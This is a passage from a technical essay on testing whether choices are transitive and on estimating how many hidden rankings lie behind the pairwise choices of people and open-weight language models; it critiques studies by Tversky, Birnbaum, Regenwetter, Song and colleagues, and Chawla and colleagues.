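He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first choices roughly fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six students' majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction. One student picked the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighboring gambles, but picked E over A 85% of the time. Another, whose description of his method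 closely matched the rule, did not think it could lead to intransitive choices, but was not sure.

The screening does not undermine the finding that particular people cycle, but it means that the study cannot show how common such people are.

A second experiment tested a more specific prediction. Students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky estimated how large a difference in ability each of 15 selected students needed before acting on it, then used those thresholds to design new applicant profiles. Cycles appeared in 30.7% of triples. The threshold rule predicted 30.2%, and the best-fitting transitive choice rates predicted 19.9%.

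Even so, Tversky could not verify which criteria the students used. He noted that one person may think of a gamble in terms of its odds and stakes, and another in terms of its average, variance and skewness. He could only display the gambles in a way that encouraged the students to use the description he had in mind.

Tversky also showed that cycles can arise without a threshold. Suppose a person compares two options attribute by attribute, transforms each difference with some increasing function, and adds up the results. He proved that with three or more attributes, this procedure is guaranteed to avoid cycles only if every function is linear, in which case the procedure is an ordinary weighted sum.

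The three-component routes from the previous section illustrate this. Each route beats one rival by 1 point on two components and loses to it by 2 points on the third. If the robot adds the raw differences, every pair ties. If it squares the differences and keeps their signs, the loss counts for 4 and the two wins for 2 in total, which produces a cycle. If it takes square roots instead, the wins outweigh the loss and the cycle runs the other way. With a single attribute, no increasing function can produce a cycle. Within this family of rules, a cycle therefore implies at least two attributes, but it does not show the exact number.

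### Error, switching or a cyclic rule

A cycle in someone's majority choices has three main explanations. The person may have one ranking but make errors, may switch between several consistent rankings, or may follow a rule that itself produces cycles, as Tversky proposed.

Error is a more plausible explanation for the intransitive choices than Tversky's statistics suggested. He rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight students, but a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, cited in *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011), found only one significant violation. Tversky had compared his test statistic with a standard chi-square distribution. That distribution does not apply when the best-fitting transitive choice rates lie on the edge of the region transitivity permits, as they do whenever the data violate the condition. A later Bayesian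 reanalysis favored Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left out models in which people switch between rankings.

They illustrate switching with a doctoral adviser who meets her student three times a week. Each time, the student offers her two of three places: the alumni center, the library or the coffee shop. She picks the alumni center over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two-thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking changes from day to day but is consistent within each day.

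The adviser's three rankings all come from one criterion, distance, so counting rankings would overstate how many criteria she has, as it did for the lottery player.

### The triangle inequality

Psychologists have a name, the triangle inequality, for the limit that the previous section derived for agents that draw rankings at random:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The same limit applies to the reverse cycle, so the sum must also be at least 1. With up to five options and no way to answer "neither", some mixture of orderings can reproduce any rates that satisfy the condition for every triple. With more options, further conditions apply.

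The random-component robot, with a sum of exactly 2, barely passes, and the majority-vote robot, with a sum of 3, fails. But the lottery player with one criterion also has a sum of 3 if it always picks the lottery more likely to have the higher payout, and the weighted-sum robot passes even though it has three components. The result is therefore evidence of how an agent chooses, but not of how many criteria it has.

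Noise can also hide a cyclic rule. If the majority-vote robot makes errors at a rate *e* on every link, its sum is 3(1 − *e*), so it passes the test once it errs on at least a third of its choices.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the inequality to 107 data sets, each combining the choices of many people. The rates fell outside the permitted region in 12 data sets, significantly so in four. With a 5% significance level, about five false alarms would be unsurprising. Combined data reveal little about individuals, however, and the researchers put less weight on these results because some of the studies may not have collected independent answers. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 people and concluded that the choices were compatible with transitive preferences.

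Choices that are consistent with transitivity may still come from a rule that permits cycles. In *Rationality or irrationality of preferences?*, a thesis supervised by Regenwetter, Guo (2018) fitted 26 probabilistic models to three experiments and found little evidence against transitivity. But models of heuristics that permit cycles also fitted the choices fairly well, and the best model varied widely between people and sets of options.

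### Birnbaum's objection and the true-and-error model

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum argues that choice rates alone cannot show whether a person's preferences are transitive. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), he criticizes the assumption that a person draws a new ranking for every choice. His *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021) gives examples of transitive preferences being judged intransitive and of intransitive preferences being judged transitive.

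In one example, a person has cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) a third of the time, has the reverse cycle a third of the time, and ranks the options A, B, C the rest of the time. The resulting rates are 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 1/3 for C over A. These rates satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, although the person's preferences are cyclic two-thirds of the time.

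In the other, a person always ranks the options A, B, C, but errs on 10% of choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so this person fails the test. Regenwetter and colleagues give exactly these rates to a second adviser in their story, whose rationality they question. That adviser might just find one comparison harder than the others.

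Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model. The experimenter asks each question twice within a short session, with other questions in between, and runs many sessions. The model assumes that true preferences stay the same within a session, so a person who gives two different answers to the same question must have made an error. If errors are independent and occur at a rate *e*, the two answers differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). A reversal rate of 18% therefore implies an error rate of 10%.

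Three questions asked twice allow 64 combinations of answers. The analyst uses the frequencies of these combinations to estimate an error rate for each question and how often the person holds each of the eight possible patterns of preference (six rankings and two cycles). The analyst then sets the probability of each cycle to zero and checks how much worse the model fits.

The repetition helps because a true cycle tends to recur. With an error rate of 10%, someone whose preferences form a cycle will give that cycle both times in 53% of sessions. Someone whose ranking differs from the cycle on one link will do so in only 0.7%.

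Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, tested the method on seven simulated choosers, each with 10,000 sessions of three questions asked twice. Six of them had a true pattern in each session and an error rate of 10%. The seventh had no underlying pattern, and the computer drew each answer independently. Five of the seven had nearly the same choice rates:

| Simulated chooser | Rates on the three links | True-and-error estimate |
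|---|---|---|
| Two opposite rankings, 33% and 67% | 0.62, 0.62, 0.39 | The two rankings, 35% and 64% |
| Five rankings, one at 40% and four at 15% | 0.66, 0.66, 0.34 | The five rankings, 40% and 15% each |
| Both cycles and one ranking, a third each, changing gradually | 0.64, 0.64, 0.37 | Cycles 32% and 33%, ranking 34% |
| The same patterns, drawn anew each session | 0.63, 0.64, 0.37 | Cycles 33% and 33%, ranking 33% |
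| Independent answers | 0.65, 0.64, 0.35 | One ranking 96%, with error rates near 35% |

All five choosers satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, so a test based on choice rates would not detect that two of them are cyclic. The true-and-error analysis clearly rejected transitivity for both. For the cyclic chooser that changed gradually, the misfit statistic rose from 61 to 7,705 when the model excluded cycles. With the same proportions in only 50 sessions, the rise would be about 38, and a rise of about 6 is enough for significance.

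This successfully recovers preference patterns, but it does not identify the criteria that produced them. The cyclic choosers' three patterns can all come from comparing two attributes, prize and probability, if the priority and the threshold vary between sessions.

Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, added 59 simulated data sets, about half from cyclic choosers. In some, the chooser's true preferences could change within a session, or its error rate depended on its true pattern, both of which violate the fitted model. The analysis still correctly classified every chooser as transitive or intransitive, and the poor fit revealed the violations. However, it underestimated the frequency of patterns with higher error rates. Tests based on choice rates would have accepted all 59 data sets as transitive.

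The last row of the table shows a weakness of the true-and-error model. An agent that draws a new ranking for every answer and never makes an error could have produced the same data, but fitting the model to those data gives a single ranking and a high error rate.

The model would do worse on the random-component robot, whose answers are independent and agree with the cycle two-thirds of the time. The model can fit independent answers at these rates only with one constant pattern plus errors, and the pattern that fits is the cycle, with an error rate of one-third. An analyst would conclude that the robot has cyclic preferences, although every ranking it follows is consistent. The triangle inequality classifies this robot correctly but misclassifies Birnbaum's cyclic choosers.

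Whether preferences persist within a session is therefore crucial, and the evidence suggests that people's do. Birnbaum and Wan report that 17 of the 18 people in the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues tended to reverse fewer choices between sessions that were closer together. The tendency was significant for nine of them.

Regenwetter's group disputed this analysis in a 2013 reply by Cha and colleagues. According to Birnbaum, the group also argued that true-and-error models either assume independent answers or become untestable. The algebra supports Birnbaum on this point. If a person prefers A in half of the sessions and errs 10% of the time, the chance of picking A twice in a session is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 41%, compared with 25% if the answers were independent.

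The two sides disagree less about how people behave than about how to test them. Birnbaum and Wan cite true-and-error studies of about 1,400 people in which only 1% to 6% showed the cycles that Tversky's rule predicts. Cycles were more common with gambles that Butler and Pogrebna designed around the rule of choosing whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. Birnbaum reports that in a reanalysis of their data, 11% of preference patterns matched the predicted cycle and 18% matched the opposite one. Butler (2020) replied in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* that this generally supported the original findings. In Birnbaum's own experiment with these gambles, 22 people answered each question 60 times over 30 sessions, and seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences. The rule that inspired the gambles cannot explain the cycles in the opposite direction, so detecting a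 cycle did not identify the criterion behind it.

### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to separate preferences from noise. They rely on the well-established finding that people decide faster when one option is much better than the other.

Lopsided noise can make someone choose A more often than B even though they prefer B on average. This could happen if they usually feel a weak pull toward A and occasionally a very strong pull toward B, in which case their choices of B would be unusually fast. If choices of A outnumber choices of B at every time limit, including very short ones, this kind of noise cannot explain the majority. A cycle in which every link passes this test is evidence of a cyclic preference.

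Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing data sets of repeated choices between lotteries. The method could determine the preferences in only some of the cycles that people produced, because response times do not reveal the preference for every pair of options. Of the cycles with determined preferences, 19% in one data set and 14% in the other involved truly intransitive preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no random utility model (one in which each option has a value plus noise) can account for these cases. They extend the conclusion to people who switch between rankings.

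For switching agents, whether the method reports a cycle depends on how response times vary with the difference in points. In each pair of the random-component robot's cycle, the option it usually chooses wins by 1 point two-thirds of the time and loses by 2 points otherwise. If larger differences led to faster answers, the robot would be faster when it chose the other option, and the method would correctly not report a cycle. If the robot took the same time for every answer, the method would wrongly report one. A language model that answers with a single token does about the same amount of computation for every pair, so its response times could not replace a person's.

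### The tests applied to language models

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, which continue a text, and half were chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to respond to users. The models chose between gambles from five sets, three adapted from Tversky and two from a later human study.

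Song and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for 60,000 trials in total. The formats differed in how the prize was written and in whether the probability was a fraction or a percentage. Each model had to answer with a single token and had no memory of earlier trials.

For each model, gamble set and format, they compared two transitive models of the choice rates with a model that allowed any rates. One transitive model required weak stochastic transitivity, and the other required the rates to fit a mixture of orderings, which for five gambles means satisfying every triangle inequality. They compared the models using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another, and counted a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against transitivity.

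Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors fell below this threshold, ten for the mixture and one for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the gambles combined percentages with dollar signs. Song and colleagues suspect that the additional training contributed, but they did not test this.

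Only about 5% of all possible sets of rates for five options fit a mixture of orderings, and about 12% satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so the low failure rate was not guaranteed. But a model with no preferences can pass easily. If it always picked the first gamble listed, its rate for every pair would be exactly 50% once Song and colleagues combined the two orders, and those rates fit a mixture of orderings. The base models' choices consistently supported the mixture, but this would also be expected if the models ignored the prizes and probabilities.

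The failures are also ambiguous, because in nine of the ten cases that failed the mixture test, the choice rates did not fail weak stochastic transitivity. Birnbaum's example shows that a single ranking with a higher error rate on some pairs can produce this pattern. One of the gamble sets may also have been faulty. Song and colleagues list the last two gambles of Tversky's second set with probabilities of 10/24 and 11/24, instead of Tversky's 14/24 and 16/24. With the listed values, both gambles have a smaller prize and a lower probability than the third, so choosing between either of them and the third involves no trade-off.

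Birnbaum's method could not resolve these ambiguities with the same data. Every trial was separate, so the data contained no sessions in which a preference could persist. The model would therefore treat all variation within a format as error. An experimenter could instead ask every question twice within one conversation and treat each conversation as a session.

Song and colleagues did not run their analysis on agents with known rules, so its sensitivity and specificity for this design are unknown. Sensitivity may be low for noisy agents. A slack robot that erred on a quarter of its choices would have a rate of 75% on each link, for a sum of 2.25. With 20 answers per pair, that sum is only about 1.5 standard errors above the limit for a single triple, though a test that combined several triples would do better. Song and colleagues present their results as a measure of consistency and make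 no claim about the process behind the answers.

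## Simulated choosers with one to five hidden orderings

Chawla and colleagues go beyond testing whether a language model's choices are transitive. Their method estimates how many rankings lie behind the choices and what those rankings are. They also tried it on simulated choosers with one, two, three or five rankings, which is the closest published work has come to validating a counting method on agents whose rankings are known.

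### Collecting the choices

The study tests seven open-weight language models, which anyone can download, on four tasks. Each task has 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. Two tasks have correct answers. In one, the model picks the US city with more people, and in the other, the isotope with the longer half-life. In the remaining two tasks, the model picks the funnier of two jokes or decides which of two pedestrians a self-driving car should sacrifice. The pedestrians come from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected people's judgments about such accidents.

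To limit the effects of order and wording, Chawla and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and under four system prompts. The prompts either assigned the model a role, such as professional comedian, or did not, and they phrased the question in one of two ways. The researchers labeled the two items with random letters and discarded any answer that was not one of those letters. They sampled each of the eight conditions several times to get a choice rate for every pair.

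### Comparing the choices with one noisy ranking

The first step is to check whether a single noisy ranking could have produced the choices. Chawla and colleagues sort the items by Borda count, which is the average rate at which an item wins against the other 49. They then take every triple of items *i*, *j*, *k* in that order and calculate how far it falls short of strong stochastic transitivity:

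max(max(*p*ᵢⱼ, *p*ⱼₖ) − *p*ᵢₖ, 0),

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the rate at which the model picks *i* over *j*. The triple in the first section's example, with rates of 70%, 80% and 60%, has a deficit of 0.2. The test statistic is the mean deficit over all 19,600 triples.

A deficit does not require a cycle, and this triple has no cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024), which Chawla and colleagues adapted for their test, splits a set of preferences into a ranking part and a cyclic part. In its three-item example, the ranking part prefers A to B and B to C with strength α, and A to C with strength 2α. The cyclic part adds β to the first two strengths and subtracts β from the third. The preferences show a deficit, breaking the strong standard, once β exceeds α/2, but they form a cycle only once β exceeds 2α, a threshold four times as large.

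Even a chooser with one ranking will show some deficit in a finite sample, because observed choice rates fluctuate. To estimate the size of this deficit, Chawla and colleagues fit a curve that converts the gap between two items' Borda counts into a choice rate. The curve can have any shape that never falls and gives 50% for a gap of zero. They then simulate 1,000 data sets from the fitted rates and compare the simulated deficits with the observed one.

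The observed deficits were larger than the simulated ones for every model and task in the published results. They were still larger when the researchers tested each combination of prompt and order separately, so mixing prompts or orders cannot fully explain the difference. The median excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine.

The study does not report running this test on simulated choosers, so the test's false-alarm rate is unknown. The letter labels could cause false alarms. In the published pseudocode, the program draws two letters once for each pair and keeps them for all prompts and both orders. If the experiment ran that way, a model's bias toward certain letters would push all of its answers about a pair in the same direction. Suppose a model is indifferent between three items but picks the letter that comes earlier in the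 alphabet 60% of the time. Its recorded rates will be 60% or 40% on each pair, and its majority choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time, the same rate as if each were decided by a coin toss. Taking more samples or fixing the prompt and order would not help. Chawla and colleagues mention the option of repeating the test with fixed labels, but they report controls only for prompt and order.

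The test also assumes that noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. If the distributions differ, a single criterion can produce a cycle, as it did for the agent that imagined one draw from each lottery. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with a stronger cycle, Efron's dice, which have these faces:

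| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. A language model could have unequal noise if, for instance, its estimate of New York's population is less uncertain than its estimate of Denver's.

An even more basic problem is that shared noise can produce exactly the same choice rates as several orderings. The agent in the first section follows the order A, B, C on 60% of occasions and C, A, B on the rest. A second agent has one score per option, and A always scores slightly higher than B. A random disturbance moves A and B together, leaving both above C 60% of the time and below it otherwise. No analysis of choice rates can tell these two agents apart. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate correlated noise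 from several rankings.

### The mixture model

The second step is to fit several rankings. The basic building block is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score θ and sets the probability of choosing *i* over *j* at

*e*^θᵢ / (*e*^θᵢ + *e*^θⱼ).

An item that scores 1 point higher than its rival wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88% of the time.

Chawla and colleagues add two features. Because language models sometimes refuse a hard choice or state that they are picking at random, the simulated chooser tosses a fair coin with probability α and otherwise follows the scores. It also has several sets of scores, called components, and draws one of them for each comparison. If component *k* has weight πₖ, the probability of choosing *i* over *j* is

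Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · *B*ₖ(*i*, *j*)],

where *B*ₖ is the Bradley–Terry probability from that component's scores. This is a noisy version of the robot that follows one reward component at random.

The model allows up to five components, and a Dirichlet process prior discourages unnecessary ones. The prior assigns weights by stick-breaking. The first component takes a random share of the total weight, the second takes a random share of what is left, and so on, with the fifth taking the remainder. A concentration parameter, γ, controls the shares. On average, the first component takes 91% of the weight if γ is 0.1 and 67% if γ is 0.5.

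The expected number of components under the prior can depend strongly on γ. Chawla and colleagues approximate the number that account for at least one of *m* comparisons as γ ln(1 + *m*/γ). With a single sample in each of the eight conditions, a task has 9,800 comparisons, so the formula gives about 1.1 components for a γ of 0.1 and 4.9 for a γ of 0.5, although many of the 4.9 would have very little weight.

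For this reason the researchers do not simply count components. They report an effective count,

exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ),

which is 1 if one component has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. They also fitted the model to people's answers to the Moral Machine, and found components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective count of about 2.6. Weights of 90%, 5% and 5% would give only 1.5, so an agent with three rankings can look much like an agent with one. The formula also ignores the rankings themselves. Two equally weighted components with the same ranking would still count as two.

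### Recovering known rankings

In the simulations, Chawla and colleagues generated choices from this same model and then fitted it to them. They varied five things:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| True number of components | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Correlation between the components' scores | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Average share of coin tosses | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Concentration parameter γ used in fitting | 0.1, 0.5 |
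| Random repetitions | 3 |

These values give 600 fits, but the study reports 720. One of its plots includes a sixth noise level, zero, which would account for the difference.

Different values often lead to the same choice, and the correlation setting reflects this. Two moral systems may conflict on a few dilemmas but agree on most others, which makes them harder to tell apart.

Recovery was good over most of the grid. The correlation between the true and estimated scores was 1.00 in an example with one component and 0.95 in an example with five, where most of the error was in the two components with the least weight. The five-component fit also underestimated the share of coin tosses. Both correlations come from single fits, not averages over the sweep.

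The method failed when there were many components and their scores were highly correlated. Heavy noise also prevented recovery, whatever the number of components. The main text describes recovery as faithful for up to four components, but the sweep did not include four, so it supports the claim only for one, two and three.

Chawla and colleagues scored the estimated weights, item scores and noise levels, but they did not compare the effective count of rankings with the true number. Their measure of error in the weights gives indirect evidence about the count. It is zero only if the estimated weights match the true ones, but it can be small even when the count is noticeably wrong. If an agent has one ranking and the fit splits the weight 90% to 10%, the error is about 0.11, while the effective count is 1.4. A confusion matrix of the kind that Wilson and Collins recommend would show how often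 the method reports two rankings for an agent with one.

When the components resemble each other, it is also hard to tell from the score correlations whether a fit has identified each one. Suppose five components have scores that correlate at 0.8, and a fit assigns the average of the five to every component. This fit has not separated the rankings at all, yet its scores would correlate with the true ones at about 0.92. If the components were uncorrelated, the same failure would give only about 0.45. A correlation of 0.95 is therefore strong evidence of separation when the components are uncorrelated, but weak evidence when they correlate at 0.8.

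The simulated choosers may also differ from the language models. Under the prior, the difference between two items' scores typically has a standard deviation of 1, so most choices are far from certain. In the fit for DeepSeek-R1 on city populations, Denver's score differs by about 25 between components. If Chawla and colleagues drew the simulated scores on the scale of their prior, the simulations did not cover choosers this decisive. In that case, Wilson and Collins's advice to match simulations to the behavior in the real data would apply.

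### When choices determine the rankings

Even with unlimited data, a method can recover a mixture only if no other mixture produces the same choice rates. Statisticians call a model with this property identifiable. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample showing that Bradley–Terry mixtures are not always identifiable.

Two hypothetical agents each use two rankings equally often. The first agent has one ranking that puts A and B at the top, so that each beats any other item 90% of the time, and one that puts both at the bottom, so that each loses 90% of the time. The second agent has one ranking with A at the top and B at the bottom, and another with these positions reversed. Both agents pick each item half the time in every pair. An agent that chose by tossing a coin would do the same, so the choices don't show which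 rankings an agent has, or even how many.

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proves that pairwise choices alone are never enough to identify every mixture of two or more components. But the mixtures they cannot identify may be rare. Zhang and colleagues prove that with two components and at least five items, almost every mixture is the only one that fits its choice rates, and the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible mixtures.

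Counting equations and unknowns makes the five-item minimum plausible. Five items form ten pairs, each giving one equation, and a mixture of two components has nine unknowns, which are four relative scores in each component and one weight. Four items give only six equations for seven unknowns. Zhang and colleagues prove the result by rewriting the choice rates as polynomial equations and using computer algebra to check that no other mixture produces the same rates as one particular mixture. A general theorem then extends this to almost all mixtures.

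No such result exists for three or more components when the data are pairwise choices. Zhang and colleagues leave the question open, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that many questions about identifying these mixtures remain unsolved. With 50 items, a five-component mixture has 249 unknown scores and weights, and there are 1,225 choice rates from which to estimate them. That is enough information in principle, but it does not prove that the answer is unique.

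The coin tosses that Chawla and colleagues added create a further ambiguity, which one can see by rearranging their formula. If *w*ₖ stands for πₖ(1 − αₖ), the probability of choosing *i* over *j* becomes

½(1 − Σₖ *w*ₖ) + Σₖ *w*ₖ · *B*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The weights and noise levels now appear only through the products *w*ₖ, so the choices cannot determine them separately. For example, an agent that has one ranking but tosses a coin for half of its choices can be described as a single component with 50% noise, for an effective count of 1. It can also be described as two equally weighted components, one without noise and one that consists entirely of coin tosses, for an effective count of 2. Both descriptions give the same rates on every pair, so only the priors can favor one over the other.

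The ambiguity shrinks as coin tosses become rarer, and it may help explain why recovery failed under heavy noise even with few components. Calculating the effective count from the *w*ₖ, rescaled to sum to 1, would remove the ambiguity. In the example, the component that only tosses coins would then drop out, so the count would be 1 under either description.

Different questions could also make the rankings easier to recover. With pairwise choices, an experimenter can't tell which answers came from the same ranking, because the model draws a new component for each comparison. Much more is possible if each answer is a full ranking. According to Fang and colleagues, rankings of six items are enough to identify almost any mixture of up to two components, and rankings of eight items are enough for up to six. Zhao and Xia show that choices from sets of two, three and four options always identify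 a mixture of two. An experimenter could ask a language model to rank eight items in one answer, but this would help only if the model used the same ranking throughout that answer. Birnbaum makes a similar assumption about people within a session.

### The counts for language models

The table gives the effective count for each model and task, followed in brackets by the median excess deficit from the first step. An asterisk marks fits where the sampling algorithm did not converge well.

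| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | Half-lives | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 (0.078) | 1.64* (0.024) | 4.08 (0.021) | 2.99 (0.017) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 (0.026) | 2.00 (0.012) | 1.99 (0.019) | 2.18 (0.017) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 (0.086) | 1.00 (0.028) | 1.00 (0.041) | 1.00 (0.024) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 (0.033) | 3.12 (0.011) | 1.00 (0.031) | 1.00 (0.011) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 (0.092) | 3.49* (0.058) | 1.00 (0.077) | 4.86 (0.063) |
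| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* (0.039) | 1.88 (0.038) | 4.48 (0.055) | 3.03 (0.030) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 (0.086) | 1.00 (0.017) | 2.97* (not given) | 1.11 (0.0002) |

Models with larger violations tend only weakly to have higher counts, with a correlation of about 0.31 across the 27 cases that have both figures. If several rankings caused the violations, one would expect a stronger relationship.

In eight cases the effective count is 1.00 even though the violations are significant. These include Gemma 4 on the Moral Machine and OLMo 3 on half-lives, which has the fifth-largest excess deficit in the table. A single Bradley–Terry component always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, with or without coin tosses, so the fitted model cannot reproduce the violations that were the reason for fitting a mixture. Either the method missed some rankings, or the violations came from something that a few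 rankings cannot represent, such as errors specific to particular pairs. If the second explanation is right, it may also account for some of the violations in the other cases.

At the other extreme, DeepSeek-R1 on the Moral Machine and OLMo 3 on populations come close to the maximum of five orderings. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) gives a reason to distrust such results. It proves that for many common mixtures, if the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong, the estimated number of components grows without limit as data accumulate. If the analyst sets a maximum, the estimate typically settles there. The extra components compensate for the wrong shape and do not correspond to real groups.

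Nobody has shown that Bradley–Terry mixtures meet the conditions of this theorem, so it is only an analogy here. But it suggests an easy check, which is to raise the maximum to ten and refit the model to increasing amounts of data. If the count keeps rising, it does not measure a fixed number of rankings. The study's narrow uncertainty ranges, such as 4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek-R1, do not rule this out because they are calculated assuming the model's form is correct.

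The Dirichlet process prior can mislead even if the components have the right shape. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, prove that under this kind of prior, the estimated number of components does not converge to the true number as the data grow. The estimate usually includes a few extra clusters with very little weight, which would barely change the effective count. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) mentions estimating the concentration parameter from the data as a remedy, but Chawla and colleagues fix it in advance. It is hard to judge how much the problem matters in a finite data set, and *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) suggests that the value of the concentration parameter may matter more.

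The two factual tasks are the study's closest equivalent to single-criterion controls, since each question names the criterion to apply. Yet the effective count exceeds 1.5 in 8 of the 14 factual cases, compared with 11 of 14 for jokes and moral dilemmas. For example, Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1's largest component ranks it 41st among the 50 cities, while two others, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third. About 14% of the triples that include Denver break the strong standard, compared with an average of about 6%.

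Chawla and colleagues interpret such results as confusion about particular items, but several components on the value-laden tasks as a plurality of values. The method does not separate the two, so they rely on the subject of the question. A model could be just as confused on the value-laden tasks, for example about what a joke means or who a pedestrian is. The factual tasks are also imperfect controls, because a model might judge a city partly by its fame, which would be a second criterion.

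Chawla and colleagues also tested whether the extra components improve predictions. They held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the missing choice rates. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations. The researchers attribute the small gains to choices on those two tasks nearly following a single ranking, but this does not fit OLMo 3's counts of 3.49 and 4.86. Evidently, a task can have a high count even when using several rankings barely improves predictions.

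### Agents that do not draw rankings at random

A mixture of orderings may also predict choices better than a single ranking even if the agent does not draw from several orderings. Makhijani and Ugander propose a model in which each item has several attributes, such as a soccer team's attack, defense and endurance. The model adds separate noise to each attribute and picks the item that wins on most of them. With three attributes, it can reproduce any choice rates among three items, including a cycle in which each item beats the next almost 100% of the time. A mixture of orderings cannot produce such a cycle because its choice rates must satisfy the triangle inequality. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with single rankings, so their results do not favor it over a majority vote across attributes.

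The agents from earlier sections show how this could affect the count. Suppose an analyst fits the mixture to an agent that follows a cycle among three options without error. The best fit would have the highest possible rate on all three links, two-thirds each. Only three equally weighted rankings produce those rates, as explained in the section on combining rules. Leaving aside the priors, the analyst would therefore count three rankings for each of three earlier agents. The majority-vote robot does have three criteria, but the robot that ignores small differences in speed has two, and the player who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more has one.

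## Games whose cycles were designed

Fitting a mixture of orderings requires assuming how the agent uses its rankings. A method from linear algebra avoids that assumption. It starts from a table of how strongly each option beats every other and breaks the table into simple patterns. Researchers have tried it on games, where the options are strategies and the table records how well each does against the others. Designers wrote the rules of these games, so the sources of the cycles are at least partly known. The same calculation applies to an agent's choices, such as those of the delivery robots.

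### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Such a table is called skew-symmetric because A's advantage over B is the negative of B's over A. For repeated choices, a common measure of advantage is the log-odds, which is 0 when an agent picks A over B half the time and 4.6 when it picks A 99% of the time.

*The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) shows how to calculate the Helmholtz–Hodge decomposition, which Singh and Davidov use to split the table into a ranking part and a cyclic part. If the table covers every pair, each option's rating is its average advantage over all the options, counting its advantage over itself as zero. The differences between ratings form the ranking part, and subtracting them from the advantages in the table leaves the cyclic part.

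Suppose an agent picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time, but A over C only 51% of the time. The log-odds are 4.60, 4.60 and 0.04, which give ratings of 1.55, 0 and −1.55. Subtracting the rating differences from the log-odds leaves 3.05 for A over B, 3.05 for B over C and −3.05 for A over C, which is a cycle. This cyclic part accounts for two-thirds of the table's sum of squares, even though the agent's majority choices follow the order A, B, C.

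When choice rates are converted to log-odds, the cyclic part is zero only if the rates fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. An agent with a single ranking will usually have a cyclic part too if its choices contain another kind of noise, such as occasional coin tosses.

An agent that never errs can appear to have cyclic preferences when it has none. Its log-odds are infinite, so the analyst might instead record 1 for the chosen option and −1 for the rejected one. If the agent follows the order A, B, C, the fitted ratings are 2/3, 0 and −2/3. Subtracting the rating differences from the recorded scores leaves a cycle with a strength of 1/3 on each link. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves a related result, that Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, fail to extract the ranking in some simple games that have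 a consistent one.

### Counting disc games

Strang, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Principal Trade-off Analysis*, write a table as a sum of "disc games". In a disc game, each option is a point in a plane, and the advantage of the point (x₁, x₂) over the point (y₁, y₂) is

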